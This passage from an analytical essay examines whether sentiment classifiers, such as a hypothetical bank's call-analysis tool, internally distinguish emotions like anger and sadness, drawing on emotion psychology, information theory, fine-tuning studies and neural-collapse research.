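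### Should anger and fear come apart in a sentiment model?

None of these theories is about software, so to get a prediction from them we have to ask which differences between anger and fear appear in the model's input, and whether keeping those differences helps it predict sentiment labels.

If emotions consisted only of valence and arousal, a model that represented them accurately should barely separate anger from fear, though a probe might do slightly better than chance by using differences in intensity. Barrett also rejects this two-dimensional view, so a clear separation would not be evidence against her theory.

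In Barrett's account, people construct instances of anger or fear with the help of concepts, and Frye and Lindquist argue that words such as "anger" and "fear" help people acquire those concepts. This suggests a difference between the two versions of the bank's tool. An encoder pretrained on text has processed these words many times in their usual contexts, so it might separate anger from fear before anyone trains it on sentiment. An encoder trained only on sound would lack that help. Barrett also doubts that emotions have consistent expressions, which gives less reason to expect anger and fear to be clearly distinct in the voice.

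Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, instead treats a small number of emotions as inherited, each with a characteristic pattern of expression and bodily change. If this is right, angry and frightened voices should contain different signals, and a voice model trained for sentiment could learn both sets of signals as signs of "negative". The theory is less useful for transcripts, which lack most of those signals.

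Critics object that theorists disagree about which emotions are basic, with lists ranging from 6 to 14 according to Scherer, and that the patterns are not consistent enough. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), an updated version of Mohammad's survey, describes the theory and its claims about universal facial expressions as hotly debated. Ekman's best-known reply is that people also learn social rules about when to hide or exaggerate what they feel. That may rescue the theory, but the tool cannot detect an expression that the caller has suppressed.

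In appraisal theory, which Scherer defends, emotions differ because people judge events differently. Someone checks, usually very fast, whether an event helps or harms her goals, who caused it, and whether she can do anything about it. A negative sentiment label corresponds roughly to the judgement that the event was harmful, so training on it does not directly reward a model for representing blame or control. A caller who says "You've charged me again" is blaming someone, while a caller who says "I don't know who has my details" is describing a threat she cannot control. A text encoder that represents who did what to whom would therefore capture much of the difference between anger and fear without representing anything specifically emotional, and a probe that appears to detect anger might be detecting blame.

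People may sometimes get angry first and then look for somebody to blame. An appraisal theorist has to show that this is not the usual order. The order hardly matters for the text model, because the blame appears in the words either way.

Cowen and Keltner (2017) showed people 2,185 short videos and found 27 varieties of emotional experience in the viewers' reports of what they felt, with blurred boundaries between them. Categories such as amusement described the reports better than valence and arousal did. A model that has learned how people describe their experiences should then distinguish many emotions that share a sentiment label, but confuse similar ones such as fear and anxiety.

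Researchers may find certain emotion categories because they offered them to participants. Scherer warns that a fixed list of emotion words can prompt answers that people would not otherwise have given. Cowen and Keltner reduced this risk by asking one group to describe their reactions freely, but free answers still have to use the emotion words a language provides.

These theories agree more in practice than their disputes suggest. Emotion Researcher's *Feelings, and the Multicomponential Approach to Emotions* reports a consensus among basic emotion, core affect and appraisal theorists that an emotion has several components. All the theories except the bare valence-arousal view are compatible with a text encoder separating anger from fear, though they differ on why, and on how well a voice encoder should do. A successful probe would therefore be evidence about the model but would not settle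 which theory of emotion is right.

### Where sentiment and emotion diverge

A calm one-star review such as "The kettle broke after a week. I don't recommend it" is a clear case of negative sentiment without an emotion. The writer judges the kettle negatively but may no longer feel much about it. In Barrett's theory, the writer still has some core affect, as everyone does at every moment, but slight unpleasantness is not anger or sadness.

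Suppose a customer complains that her bank has sent a fourth welcome letter to her cat, and jokes that the cat is considering a mortgage. She is criticising the bank, but she is also enjoying herself. Scherer notes that valence ratings are often ambiguous between how good or bad the thing someone is reacting to is and how good or bad the person feels. Here the bank's conduct is bad and her feeling is pleasant, so the right sentiment label depends on which of them the annotators were asked about. Knowing that she feels amused would not tell you whether she has a good opinion of the bank. Sentiment is therefore not simply emotion with less detail, and treating anger as a finer version of "negative" is only a rule of thumb.

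The widow's call is harder for the vendor. Suppose she tells the agent that her husband was the kindest man she ever knew, and that he always dealt with the accounts. She evaluates him very positively and the bank not at all. If the tool marks the call as negative, it must be responding to her grief, or at least to the words and tone that go with grief, since she has expressed no low opinion of anything. That makes it a very crude emotion detector. According to Scherer, and to Deonna and Teroni, the love that her grief expresses is not itself an emotion, but the grief is.

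Surprise can be positive or negative. A customer who writes "I couldn't believe it when I opened my statement" might have found an unexpected refund or an unexpected fee. In Fontaine and colleagues' scheme, surprise would differ from other states mainly in unpredictability, which a sentiment label does not record. A sentiment model could classify the message correctly in both cases without showing that the customer was surprised.

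"Satisfaction" causes trouble for everyone because it names both a judgement and a feeling. The AI Act's preamble lists it as an emotion, and firms measure it with star ratings. Psychologists give the Act some support. It is one of Cowen and Keltner's 27 categories, and a program that Scherer wrote to sort emotion words puts those beginning with "satisf" under contentment. The program has separate classes for words such as "good" and "lousy", which are merely positive or negative. (It also puts "frustrated" under disappointment rather than anger, a choice that Scherer admits rests on his own judgement.)

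A customer who ticks "satisfied" on a form is probably reporting that the service met her expectations. A tool that infers satisfaction from her relaxed voice cannot observe her expectations, so it is much more naturally understood as inferring how she feels. The same word can therefore name a sentiment in one product and an emotion in another, depending on the evidence each product uses.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

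The frightened caller may speak calmly, and the agent may think he is irritated. What he feels, what his words and voice express, and what the agent perceives then all differ. A claim that a model has learned to recognise emotions could be about any of the three.

Emotion datasets often record perceived emotion. In GoEmotions, for example, annotators labelled comments written by strangers. *Emotional Words* notes that it is still unclear whether the emotions that readers or algorithms find in a text match what its author felt. Earlier studies of speech and video had found discrepancies between how people described their own emotions and how others described them. A probe that is right about "anger" 90 percent of the time therefore agrees with the annotators 90 percent of the time, but this does not establish how often the writers were angry.

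Better labels would help only to a limited extent. Scherer holds that asking people is the only way to learn what they subjectively feel, and Barrett wrote in 2006 that no instrument could confirm that a person was angry or sad. If Barrett is also right that some people do not distinguish their anger from their sadness, even asking them may not produce a precise answer.

The dispute is sharpest over faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on six emotions, including anger, fear and sadness. They concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl for other reasons. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often angry people scowl and how often scowling people are angry, because the two rates can differ a great deal.

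A calculation with invented figures for the bank's callers shows how. Suppose that 10 percent of callers are angry, that 30 percent of angry callers raise their voices, and that 5 percent of the others do. Then

P(angry | raised voice) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.40

An expression can carry information about an emotion and still be a poor basis for judging an individual. A caller who raises their voice is four times as likely to be angry as the average caller, but a tool that reported anger whenever it detected a raised voice would be wrong in 60 percent of its reports and would miss 70 percent of the angry callers.

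Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied in *Mapping the Passions* that the debate had focused on six emotions and a stereotyped face for each. They argue that expressions are much more informative when researchers consider dozens of emotions, and the voice and body as well as the face. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to study 16 facial expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, and found that they occurred in similar contexts around the world.

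These replies make it hard to argue that expressions are uninformative, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can read an individual's feelings from them. Agreement among observers is evidence about perceived emotion, and the network had learned from people's labels. Even if a certain smile is common at weddings everywhere, a guest who smiles that way may be miserable.

### What it takes to recognise an emotion

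"Recognising" an emotion normally means identifying it correctly, since nobody can recognise anger in a person who is not angry. Barrett and her colleagues give good reason to doubt that tools can dependably recognise felt emotion. That unreliability does not exempt the tools from the AI Act, because the Act refers to "identifying or inferring" emotions, and a tool that wrongly infers that an employee is angry has still inferred an emotion.

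A more modest sense of "recognise" is more useful for a model's internal representations. In this sense, recognising anger and sadness means responding differently to what observers would perceive as each. Even so, Premise 2, that carrying information which separates such emotions amounts to recognising them, is false as it stands. When a woman looks at a friend, her retina carries the visual information she uses to recognise him, but her retina does not recognise him. The information has to make some difference to what she does or thinks next. The bank's tool gives the widow and the furious caller the same label, and a probe that can tell them apart does not show that the difference affects anything the tool does.

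A defender of the premise could point to a human agent whose form has only three sentiment boxes. She recognises that a caller is frightened but ticks "negative", and the defender could argue that the tool likewise recognises fear without showing it in its output. One answer is that the agent could tell a colleague about the fear if asked, and would probably speak to the caller more gently, while the tool could do neither without a new output layer.

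General language models are more like the agent because anyone can ask them questions, although Iyer and colleagues found that the models' answers reveal only part of the information they contain. The bank's tool would also be comparable to the agent if it computed something like anger in reaching the answer "negative" and would have answered differently without it. The tool would then be using that information, and "recognising" would be a reasonable word for this, at least for anger as a listener would perceive it.

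If a sentiment tool only carries information about emotions, a weaker premise is easier to defend, namely that the tool could learn to recognise emotions as observers perceive them with a modest amount of further training. This premise supports at most the conclusion that a permitted product is close to having a restricted ability, not that it already has one. How much further training the product would need depends on how clearly its encoder separates emotions that share a sentiment label.

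## How much emotion a sentiment score reveals by itself

The bank can learn something about its callers' emotions from the sentiment tool's output, without looking inside the encoder. For example, a caller the tool marks as positive is probably not furious. Information theory can be used to measure how much such a label reveals about emotion, and it shows why an output can never contain more information about emotion than the representation does.

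### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an unknown, such as the emotion E that annotators would assign to a text:

H(E) = −Σ P(e) log₂ P(e)

The sum runs over all possible emotions. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Two equally common emotions give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. Entropy is lower if some emotions are much more common than others, because the emotion is then easier to guess.

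Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty from learning something else, such as the sentiment label S:

I(E; S) = H(E) − H(E | S)

Here H(E | S) is the average entropy of the emotion once the label is known. The mutual information is zero if the emotions occur in the same proportions under every label, and it equals H(E) if the label always determines the emotion.

Suppose that joy, anger, sadness and fear are equally common, and that a perfect classifier marks joy as positive and the other three as negative. The emotion starts with 2 bits of entropy. A positive label removes all of it, while a negative label leaves three equally likely emotions, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Therefore

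H(E | S) = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits

I(E; S) = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

Without the sentiment label, the best guess is right 25 percent of the time. With it, the best guess is always right for positive texts and right one time in three for negative ones, or 50 percent of the time overall. The label therefore doubles the accuracy of guessing emotions, but it doesn't help tell anger from sadness, because all of the improvement comes from separating joy from the rest.

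The vendor's reply assumes the classifier makes no mistakes. A tool might mark 90 percent of angry texts as negative but only 60 percent of sad ones, and call the rest neutral. Given equal numbers of angry and sad texts, 60 percent of the texts it marked negative would be angry, and 80 percent of those it wrongly marked neutral would be sad. Missed negatives are common enough to matter. When *GoEmotions* fine-tuned BERT on sentiment groups, the model missed 24 percent of the negative comments. Those misses would reveal something about emotion only if the model missed some negative emotions more often than others.

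### Why the score cannot reveal more than the representation

On the way from the text x to the representation h, the three probabilities and the label, each step uses only the result of the one before. The data-processing inequality therefore applies:

I(E; label) ≤ I(E; probabilities) ≤ I(E; h) ≤ I(E; x)

The inequality means that no calculation on h can add information about emotion that h lacks. If an angry text and a sad text have the same h, the output layer must give them the same probabilities. The inequality requires that the output layer receive only h. If a vendor also gave that layer a measurement of loudness, the limit would be the information about emotion that h and the loudness contain together.

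The inequality sets only a lower bound on the emotional information in h. If the probabilities separate angry callers from sad ones, h must hold at least that much information about the difference. But h may separate the two groups perfectly even when the probabilities don't, because the output layer can discard that information. Testing a tool's outputs can therefore show that its encoder carries emotional information, but showing that it carries none requires testing the representation itself.

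### Confidence scores reveal more than labels

Some products show the probability behind the label as a confidence score. Take a set of texts that a tool has correctly marked as negative, half of them angry and half sad. The label is the same for all of them, so it provides zero bits about which emotion each text expresses. Now suppose that 80 percent of the angry texts and 40 percent of the sad ones have a negative score above 0.9. Then

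P(angry | score above 0.9) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

Of the texts that score below 0.9, 75 percent are sad. Someone who guesses anger above 0.9 and sadness below it will be right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent from the label alone. The mutual information between the emotion and whether the score exceeds 0.9 is only about 0.12 bits out of 1, so most of the uncertainty remains even though the guesses are noticeably better. The exact score provides at least this much information, because it determines whether a text is above 0.9, and it might provide more.

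These percentages are invented, and whether real scores differ in this way depends on how the tool was trained and how people express each emotion. The word lists in *GoEmotions* give some reason to expect differences. Anger is strongly associated with "hate", "angry" and several swear words, but grief only with "died" and "rip". A sentiment model might therefore give the furious caller's transcript a more confident score than the widow's. Whether anger would also score more confidently than ordinary sadness is harder to predict, because "sad" is more strongly associated with sadness than any single word is with anger.

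A confidence score doesn't measure how strongly someone feels, since a good classifier could give a score of 0.99 to a calm review of a broken kettle.

### The calculation on a real set of labels

*GoEmotions* divides its emotions into 12 positive, 11 negative and 4 ambiguous ones, and also groups them into six broader families, with neutral separate in both versions. All the positive emotions belong to the joy family and all the ambiguous ones to surprise, so the sentiment group determines the family unless the comment is negative, in which case the family can be anger, disgust, fear or sadness. The table assumes that all categories are equally common and that the tool always identifies the right sentiment group.

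| Categories | Entropy (bits) | Removed by sentiment | Remaining | Best guess if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, anger, sadness, fear | 2.00 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 33% |
| Six families and neutral | 2.81 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 25% |
| 27 emotions and neutral | 4.81 | 1.63 | 3.18 | 9% |

Knowing a comment's sentiment removes about a third of the uncertainty about which emotion it expresses when the full list of emotions is used. It removes more than half when the emotions are grouped into families, but all the remaining uncertainty is then about which negative emotion the comment expresses.

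In real data, some emotions are much more common than others. *Cross Domain Emotion Recognition using Few Shot Knowledge Transfer* (2021) counts 5,512 GoEmotions comments for admiration and 96 for grief. Of the 36,308 single-label comments that Iyer and colleagues used, 12,823 are neutral, so anyone who always answers "neutral" is right 35 percent of the time. In that sample, knowing the sentiment group leaves at most 2.3 bits of uncertainty on average, because it identifies every neutral comment and no group contains more than 12 emotions. This is lower than the 3.18 bits in the table, but recognising neutral comments doesn't help separate anger from sadness. Guessing the most common emotion in a group works worst for rare emotions. Only 39 of the comments express grief, so someone who always picks the most common negative emotion would never recognise the grief of a person like the widow.

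The grouping is also somewhat artificial. *GoEmotions* assigned emotions to sentiment groups in advance and showed them to annotators in a table arranged by sentiment, which may have made the annotations fit the groups better. About 17 percent of comments carry more than one emotion label. Relief counts as positive, although Google, in describing the dataset, says it conveys both positive and negative sentiment. A real tool might mark "I am so glad this is over" as positive or negative, and its label would then reveal less about the emotion than a perfect grouping does.

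### What a perfect measure of valence would reveal

A vendor could replace the confidence score with a valence rating. Research on human ratings of words can show how much emotion such a rating could reveal at best. This research involves no sentiment model, so it doesn't show what a particular tool has learned.

In *Emotion Representation Mapping for Automatic Lexicon Construction (Mostly) Performs on Human Level*, Buechel and Hahn (2018) trained a small neural network to predict people's ratings of words for five emotions from ratings of the same words for valence, arousal and sometimes dominance (how much in control one feels). "Terrorism", for example, has a valence of 1.6 and an arousal of 7.4 on scales from 1 to 9. On words the network had not seen, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings across eight datasets in four languages was .93 for joy, .86 for anger, .84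 for fear, .82 for sadness and .75 for disgust. In *Representation Mapping* (2018), Buechel and Hahn also got good results with a much simpler method, which averages the emotion ratings of the 20 words with the most similar valence, arousal and dominance.

Valence mattered most to Buechel and Hahn's model. Removing it from a linear version lowered the average correlation by .12, compared with .04 for removing arousal and less than .01 for removing dominance. One of their datasets also allows a comparison with valence alone. In *Basic Emotions in the Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL BE)* (2015), Wierzba, Riegel and colleagues asked 265 people how strongly 2,902 Polish words evoked each emotion, and correlated the answers with valence ratings from an earlier study. The table gives each correlation without its sign, which is negative for the four unpleasant emotions.

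| Emotion | Valence alone | Valence and arousal, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | .91 | .95 |
| Anger | .80 | .87 |
| Sadness | .74 | .83 |
| Fear | .70 | .81 |
| Disgust | .77 | .83 |

It would be easy to conclude that valence reveals anger and sadness quite well. But words that evoke anger usually evoke sadness too, and in Wierzba and colleagues' data the two ratings have a correlation of .78 with each other. A program that detected only that a word was unpleasant would do well on both. The more relevant question is whether valence predicts which of the two emotions a word evokes more strongly. The published correlations and standard deviations are enough to work this out:

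r(valence, anger − sadness) = (−0.80 × 0.98 + 0.74 × 0.99) / √(0.98² + 0.99² − 2 × 0.78 × 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ −0.08

The same calculation for joy minus anger gives 0.95. Valence therefore predicts very well whether a word evokes more joy than anger, but barely predicts whether it evokes more anger than sadness. Arousal is no better at distinguishing anger from sadness, with a correlation of about 0.01, even though angry people are usually more activated than sad ones. However, more than half of the words evoked little anger or sadness, so the difference between the two ratings is often mostly noise. The relationship could be stronger among very emotional words.

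Ratings of the emotions themselves show the same pattern. In *Dimensional Emotion Detection from Categorical Emotion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2019) represent each emotion word by its valence, arousal and dominance. On a scale from 0 to 1, "anger" has a valence of .167, "sad" .225 and "joy" .980. *Emoji as Affective Symbols* reports mean valence ratings of 6.94 for happy emoji, emoticons and faces, 3.27 for angry ones and 3.22 for sad ones. The angry and sad means differ by 0.05, and each has a standard deviation of nearly 0.8.

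Adding arousal helps separate some pairs of emotions. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026), which describes a system for tracking valence and arousal in writing over time, gives "nervous", "very sad" and "tired" the same lowest valence and separates them only by arousal. Other pairs still overlap. *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Dimensional and Categorical Emotion Recognition in-the-wild* (2019) found that a single combination of valence and arousal could correspond to at least five or six emotions in its data on faces. According to *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026), anger and disgust overlap on those two scales, and dominance separates them better. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Buechel and Hahn's finding that dominance adds little, because an average over five emotions can hide a benefit for one pair.

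People also lose information when they give ratings instead of naming an emotion. In *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (2026), participants judged a small robot's expressions. Their valence and arousal ratings fell in the same quarter of the valence-arousal space as the intended emotion 35 percent of the time, while the emotion names they chose did so 48 percent of the time. Robot expressions are an unusual test, but the result suggests that even a tool with human-level valence and arousal scores would reveal less than one that named emotions.

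A real tool has to estimate valence, which adds further errors. *Detecting Emotion Primitives from Speech and their use in discerning Categorical Emotions* (2020) tried to tell angry speech from neutral speech. Human valence ratings worked best, but the valence scores of a model trained on speech were close to useless, while its arousal scores worked well. A voice sentiment score that partly tracks arousal may measure sentiment less accurately than a pure valence score but separate anger from sadness better.

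### Three labels, scores and scores over time

A product that shows only positive, neutral or negative indicates whether a caller's emotion is likely to be pleasant, and usually little more. If 80 percent of a bank's negative calls come from angry customers, a manager who reads "negative" as "angry" will be right 80 percent of the time, even though the tool cannot distinguish anger from sadness. The label works as a crude anger detector there because other negative emotions are rare, so it would not work on a helpline for bereaved customers.

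Confidence scores can separate emotions within the negative class only if those emotions tend to receive different scores. The results on valence suggest that a score measuring only pleasantness would barely separate anger from sadness. But a classifier's confidence can differ for other reasons, such as the words people use, so a vendor would have to check whether its own tool's scores separate the two.

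A weak difference can add up over a call. Return to the angry and sad texts, and suppose that the tool scores each turn of a conversation with a caller who remains either angry or sad throughout. A score above 0.9 doubles the odds of anger, and a lower score divides them by three. After n turns, k of which scored above 0.9, the odds are

P(angry) / P(sad) = 2^k × (1/3)^(n − k)

Three high scores in a row make anger 89 percent likely. If the turns are otherwise independent, the best guess is right 70 percent of the time after one turn, 83 percent after five and 91 percent after ten.

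The figures for five and ten turns are optimistic because real turns are not independent. A caller who swears out of habit may get high scores throughout, and ten such scores are hardly better evidence than one. Still, a timeline of scores can reveal much more than any single score, and a product that stores a timeline for every customer may reveal even more.

The vendor can limit this by showing only labels, or one average per call. The data-processing inequality guarantees that neither reveals more than the full timeline. Either change would make the output less informative about emotion, but the encoder would stay the same and the tool would still compute h for every turn.

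## Why training on a coarse label can leave finer distinctions in a model

Sentiment training neither rewards nor penalises an encoder for separating anger from sadness, because the training error is the same either way as long as the output layer maps both to "negative". Whether the difference remains in h depends on what the encoder represented before sentiment training and how that training changes it.

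A sentiment model could represent anger and grief differently for three reasons. First, the encoder may have learned the difference during pretraining, and fine-tuning may not have erased it. Second, sentiment training itself may teach the encoder to detect each emotion, because signs of either help to predict "negative". Third, angry and grieving texts start out as different inputs, and training may never make their representations identical, even though they share a label.

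The explanation that needs the fewest assumptions is that training doesn't completely merge inputs that share a label. Even an encoder with random weights gives different numbers to "furious" and "funeral", so the difference remains unless training removes it.

Signs of anger and signs of grief are both useful for judging sentiment, which explains why a sentiment model has to detect both, but not why they would still be separate in the encoder's last layer. Suppose the encoder computes two numbers, a for signs of anger and g for signs of grief, and the output layer scores negativity as a + g. The model would give exactly the same answers if the encoder added the two numbers itself and passed on only their sum.

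### What fine-tuning erases

Pretraining rewards an encoder directly for telling emotions apart. If the hidden word in "She was ___ after the funeral" could be "furious" or "heartbroken", the model predicts it better by representing whatever in the context favours one over the other. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) makes this point precisely for general language models. It proves, for a simple two-way choice, that the spread of representations within a category of words must be at least proportional to

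I(word; context | category)

which is how much the context reveals about the word once the category is known. In 13 of the 14 models it measured, differences between contexts of the same word made up 79 to 91 percent of all the variation in the representations. This fits with what Iyer and colleagues found when their probes recovered emotions from models with no special sentiment training.

Fine-tuning could then destroy the distinction. Each training step changes the encoder's weights to reduce the sentiment error, even if the change erases other information that depends on the same weights. Researchers call this forgetting.

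Any loss of finer distinctions should be greatest near the output layer. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) fine-tuned BERT on film-review sentiment and three other tasks, and found large changes in the top layers but hardly any in the lower ones. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) also found that the higher layers change more. In its experiments, fine-tuning pushed groups of texts with different labels apart but largely preserved the groups' relative positions. Training can separate negative texts from positive ones without moving angry texts closer to sad ones.

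Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues measured forgetting in sentiment models in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020). They fine-tuned three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, with a single pass through 67,000 labelled examples from film reviews, and trained linear probes on every layer before and after fine-tuning. The probes tested for grammar and meaning, not emotion. One had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and another whether a noun or verb had been replaced. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for probes on the part of the representation that the output layer uses.

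| Encoder | Swapped words, layers 0–6 | Swapped words, layers 7–12 | Replaced word, layers 0–6 | Replaced word, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −1.02 | −4.63 | −0.02 | −1.28 |
| RoBERTa | −2.41 | −7.22 | −1.09 | −2.40 |
| ALBERT | −1.94 | −5.15 | −0.90 | −2.75 |

Fine-tuning also made BERT and RoBERTa worse at predicting missing words. Mosbach and colleagues traced this damage to the last few layers by restoring the original layers, starting from the top.

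The losses are modest, and other tasks may cause even less forgetting. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) fine-tuned BERT on three tasks other than sentiment, and most of the changes it found in grammatical information were no bigger than the differences between two training runs with different random starting points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the missing information was gone or a linear probe could just no longer read it.

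These studies did not test for emotion, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would preserve information about it better or worse than information about word order. Fine-tuning might preserve it, because a sentiment model needs to detect emotional language above all. But the model also has to reduce that language to a single judgement, so fine-tuning might compress it more than grammar.

### When emotional cues help to predict sentiment

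Research on race provides the clearest evidence that a model represents a feature more strongly when that feature is useful. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network from scratch to predict whether a tweet had originally contained a positive or a negative emoji. They chose 166,000 tweets so that dialects associated with Black and white Americans were equally common under both labels, which meant that knowing the dialect did not help predict the label. A second classifier trained on the network's representations still identified the dialect 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 83.9 percent for a network trained directly on dialect.

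Elazar and Goldberg then made one dialect more common among the positive tweets and the other more common among the negative ones. The second classifier's accuracy rose to 73.5 percent, even though they still trained and tested it on balanced data. The network apparently represented dialect more strongly because dialect now helped predict the label.

Something similar could happen with emotions that share a label. If annotators mark angry callers as negative almost every time but often mark sad callers as neutral, the difference between anger and sadness helps predict the label, and training rewards the encoder for representing it. A vendor could reduce this effect by asking annotators to label sad calls more consistently, but the balanced experiment suggests that the encoder would still represent some of the difference.

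The Yelp network that Song and Shmatikov trained to predict star ratings also carried information about who wrote each review, although that information was of little use for predicting ratings. The correlation between author and rating was only 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and Shmatikov suspect that varied training data leads networks to develop more general features than the task needs. In their experiments on faces, networks trained to recognise gender and networks trained to recognise individuals developed very similar lower layers early in training. If that is also true of text, a sentiment network's lower layers may resemble an emotion network's, even if its upper layers do not.

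Some evidence also suggests that emotional information adds little to sentiment prediction. Khan and colleagues trained small classifiers to correct the sentiment answers of their two general Qwen2.5 models. Some classifiers received only the model's sentiment score, while others also received eight emotion scores from its representations. The emotion scores did not consistently help on 20,000 Amazon reviews. *Retrofitting Light-weight Language Models for Emotions using Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) adjusted BERT and RoBERTa to represent emotion before fine-tuning them for sentiment, and found that ordinary fine-tuning was hard to improve on.

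Both results are ambiguous. Extra emotional information might not help because sentiment models don't need it, or because they already have it.

### Neural collapse

The strongest theoretical reason to expect anger and sadness to merge is a phenomenon called neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks that continued training after they already classified every training example correctly. In the last layer, examples with the same label moved steadily closer to their average. The averages became equally far apart, so with three sentiment labels they would form the corners of an equilateral triangle.

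This happens because the usual training loss, −log P(correct label), never reaches zero. Even after the model correctly labels a text as negative, the loss still falls if the model raises the probability of that label from 0.99 to 0.999. Training therefore keeps pushing the model's representations of all negative texts in the direction that the output layer maps to "negative". Differences in other directions don't lower the loss, and a common penalty on large weights tends to shrink those differences.

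Researchers measure the result by comparing the spread of representations within labels, Σ_W, with the spread between the labels' averages, Σ_B:

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

Here C is the number of labels, Σ_B⁺ is a pseudoinverse that counts only the directions in which the labels' averages differ, and Tr sums the diagonal of the resulting matrix. NC₁ can therefore be zero while texts with the same label still differ in other directions, where a probe could separate them. If collapse is complete, Σ_W itself is zero, so every negative text has the same h and no probe on the last layer could separate angry texts from sad ones.

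In theory, complete collapse is the best possible solution to the training problem when all labels are equally common. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to transformers, which include BERT. But *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce this solution in practice.

There are several reasons to doubt that the bank's text encoder would collapse. One is that fine-tuning is usually short, and collapse takes a long time. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse when fine-tuning BERT on two text classification tasks for the standard number of training steps. Neither task was sentiment, but both used only a few labels, as sentiment does.

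A model's representations of examples with the same label also collapse less when the task is difficult. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio of variation within labels to variation between them is about 0.0001 for recognising handwritten digits but above 1 for a hard set of photographs. Sentiment is probably closer to the photographs, since people often disagree about the right label.

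A third doubt is whether collapse extends to inputs the model has not seen, such as new calls to the bank. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that it did not extend to test photographs, but other researchers have found that it does.

Most of this research concerns the last layer. *A Good Start Matters* (2025) reports that later studies also found varying degrees of collapse in intermediate layers. A probe on a middle layer might therefore separate anger from sadness even if one on the last layer could not.

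### The information bottleneck

A second theoretical argument for merging comes from information theory. The information bottleneck is a training objective that rewards an encoder for information about the label and charges it for information about the input:

maximise I(h; S) − β I(h; x)

The positive number β sets the price of each bit. If a text determines its label, the information that h contains about the text has two parts:

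I(h; x) = I(h; S) + I(h; x | S)

The second part is all the information h contains about the text beyond its label. This information adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best encoder keeps none of it. That encoder would not distinguish between two texts with the same label, even if one expressed anger and the other sadness.

Ordinary sentiment training does not include this penalty. The Yelp network's last layer still revealed who wrote a review, so even if such training compresses the input anyway, the compression in that network was incomplete.

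Song and Shmatikov also tried penalising networks for retaining information in general, with a further penalty on the specific information they wanted to remove. This worked well for the network that told indoor from outdoor photographs. A classifier's accuracy at naming the type of scene fell to 2.3 percent, barely better than guessing, while the network lost only 1.6 points of accuracy on its own task. The method worked badly for a network trained to identify people, whose accuracy fell from 77 to 30 percent while much of the unwanted information remained. They did not report results for this method on text.

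### Merged classes that stay apart

Even a network that has collapsed by the usual measure can preserve finer distinctions. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes in a standard collection of small photographs into five arbitrary pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs shared one label, cats and ships shared another, and so on. They trained a network on these labels until its representations had collapsed into five groups.

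They then tried to recover the ten original classes without using the original labels. They split the photographs under each coarse label into two groups according to their representations, then trained a linear classifier to recognise the groups. On new photographs, the classifier identified the original classes with more than 93 percent accuracy, about as well as the same type of network trained on all ten classes. The division within each coarse label was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

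A classifier can recover finer groups from nearly collapsed representations because it can magnify small differences. If two labels are 10 units apart and two groups within a label are 0.001 apart, the gap between the groups hardly affects NC₁. A classifier can multiply that gap by 10,000 and separate the groups perfectly if the random variation within each group is even smaller than the gap. Near-collapse therefore doesn't show that a sentiment model has lost the distinction between anger and sadness.

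Aeroplanes and dogs look nothing alike, however, whereas anger and sadness share a label for a reason. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on 20 natural categories, each containing five similar classes, it preserved less. Within one category of vehicles, it separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but mixed bicycles with motorcycles. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. (They judged this from two-dimensional plots, and a probe trained on the names of the classes might have separated more of them.)

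The transcripts of a furious caller and a grieving widow may both be labelled negative, but they share so little vocabulary that a sentiment model might separate them quite well. Annoyance and disappointment are probably expressed in more similar words, so the model might hardly separate them at all.

In Yang and colleagues' five-label experiment, two types of network preserved the original classes, but a third, VGG, did not. The training settings also affected how clear the divisions between classes were. During training, the representations first formed ten groups that matched the original classes and only later gathered into five. This suggests that a short period of sentiment training would leave more of the finer structure than a long one.

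*BioCLIP 2* (2025) supports the general finding with photographs of plants and animals. It trained a model on species names and found that the model preserved differences within a species. Those differences lay at right angles to the differences between species, where they would not interfere with telling species apart. An ordinary sentiment classifier may preserve less, because it has only three unrelated labels, whereas this model learned to match photographs to written names that reflect how species are related.

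### From sentiment to emotion

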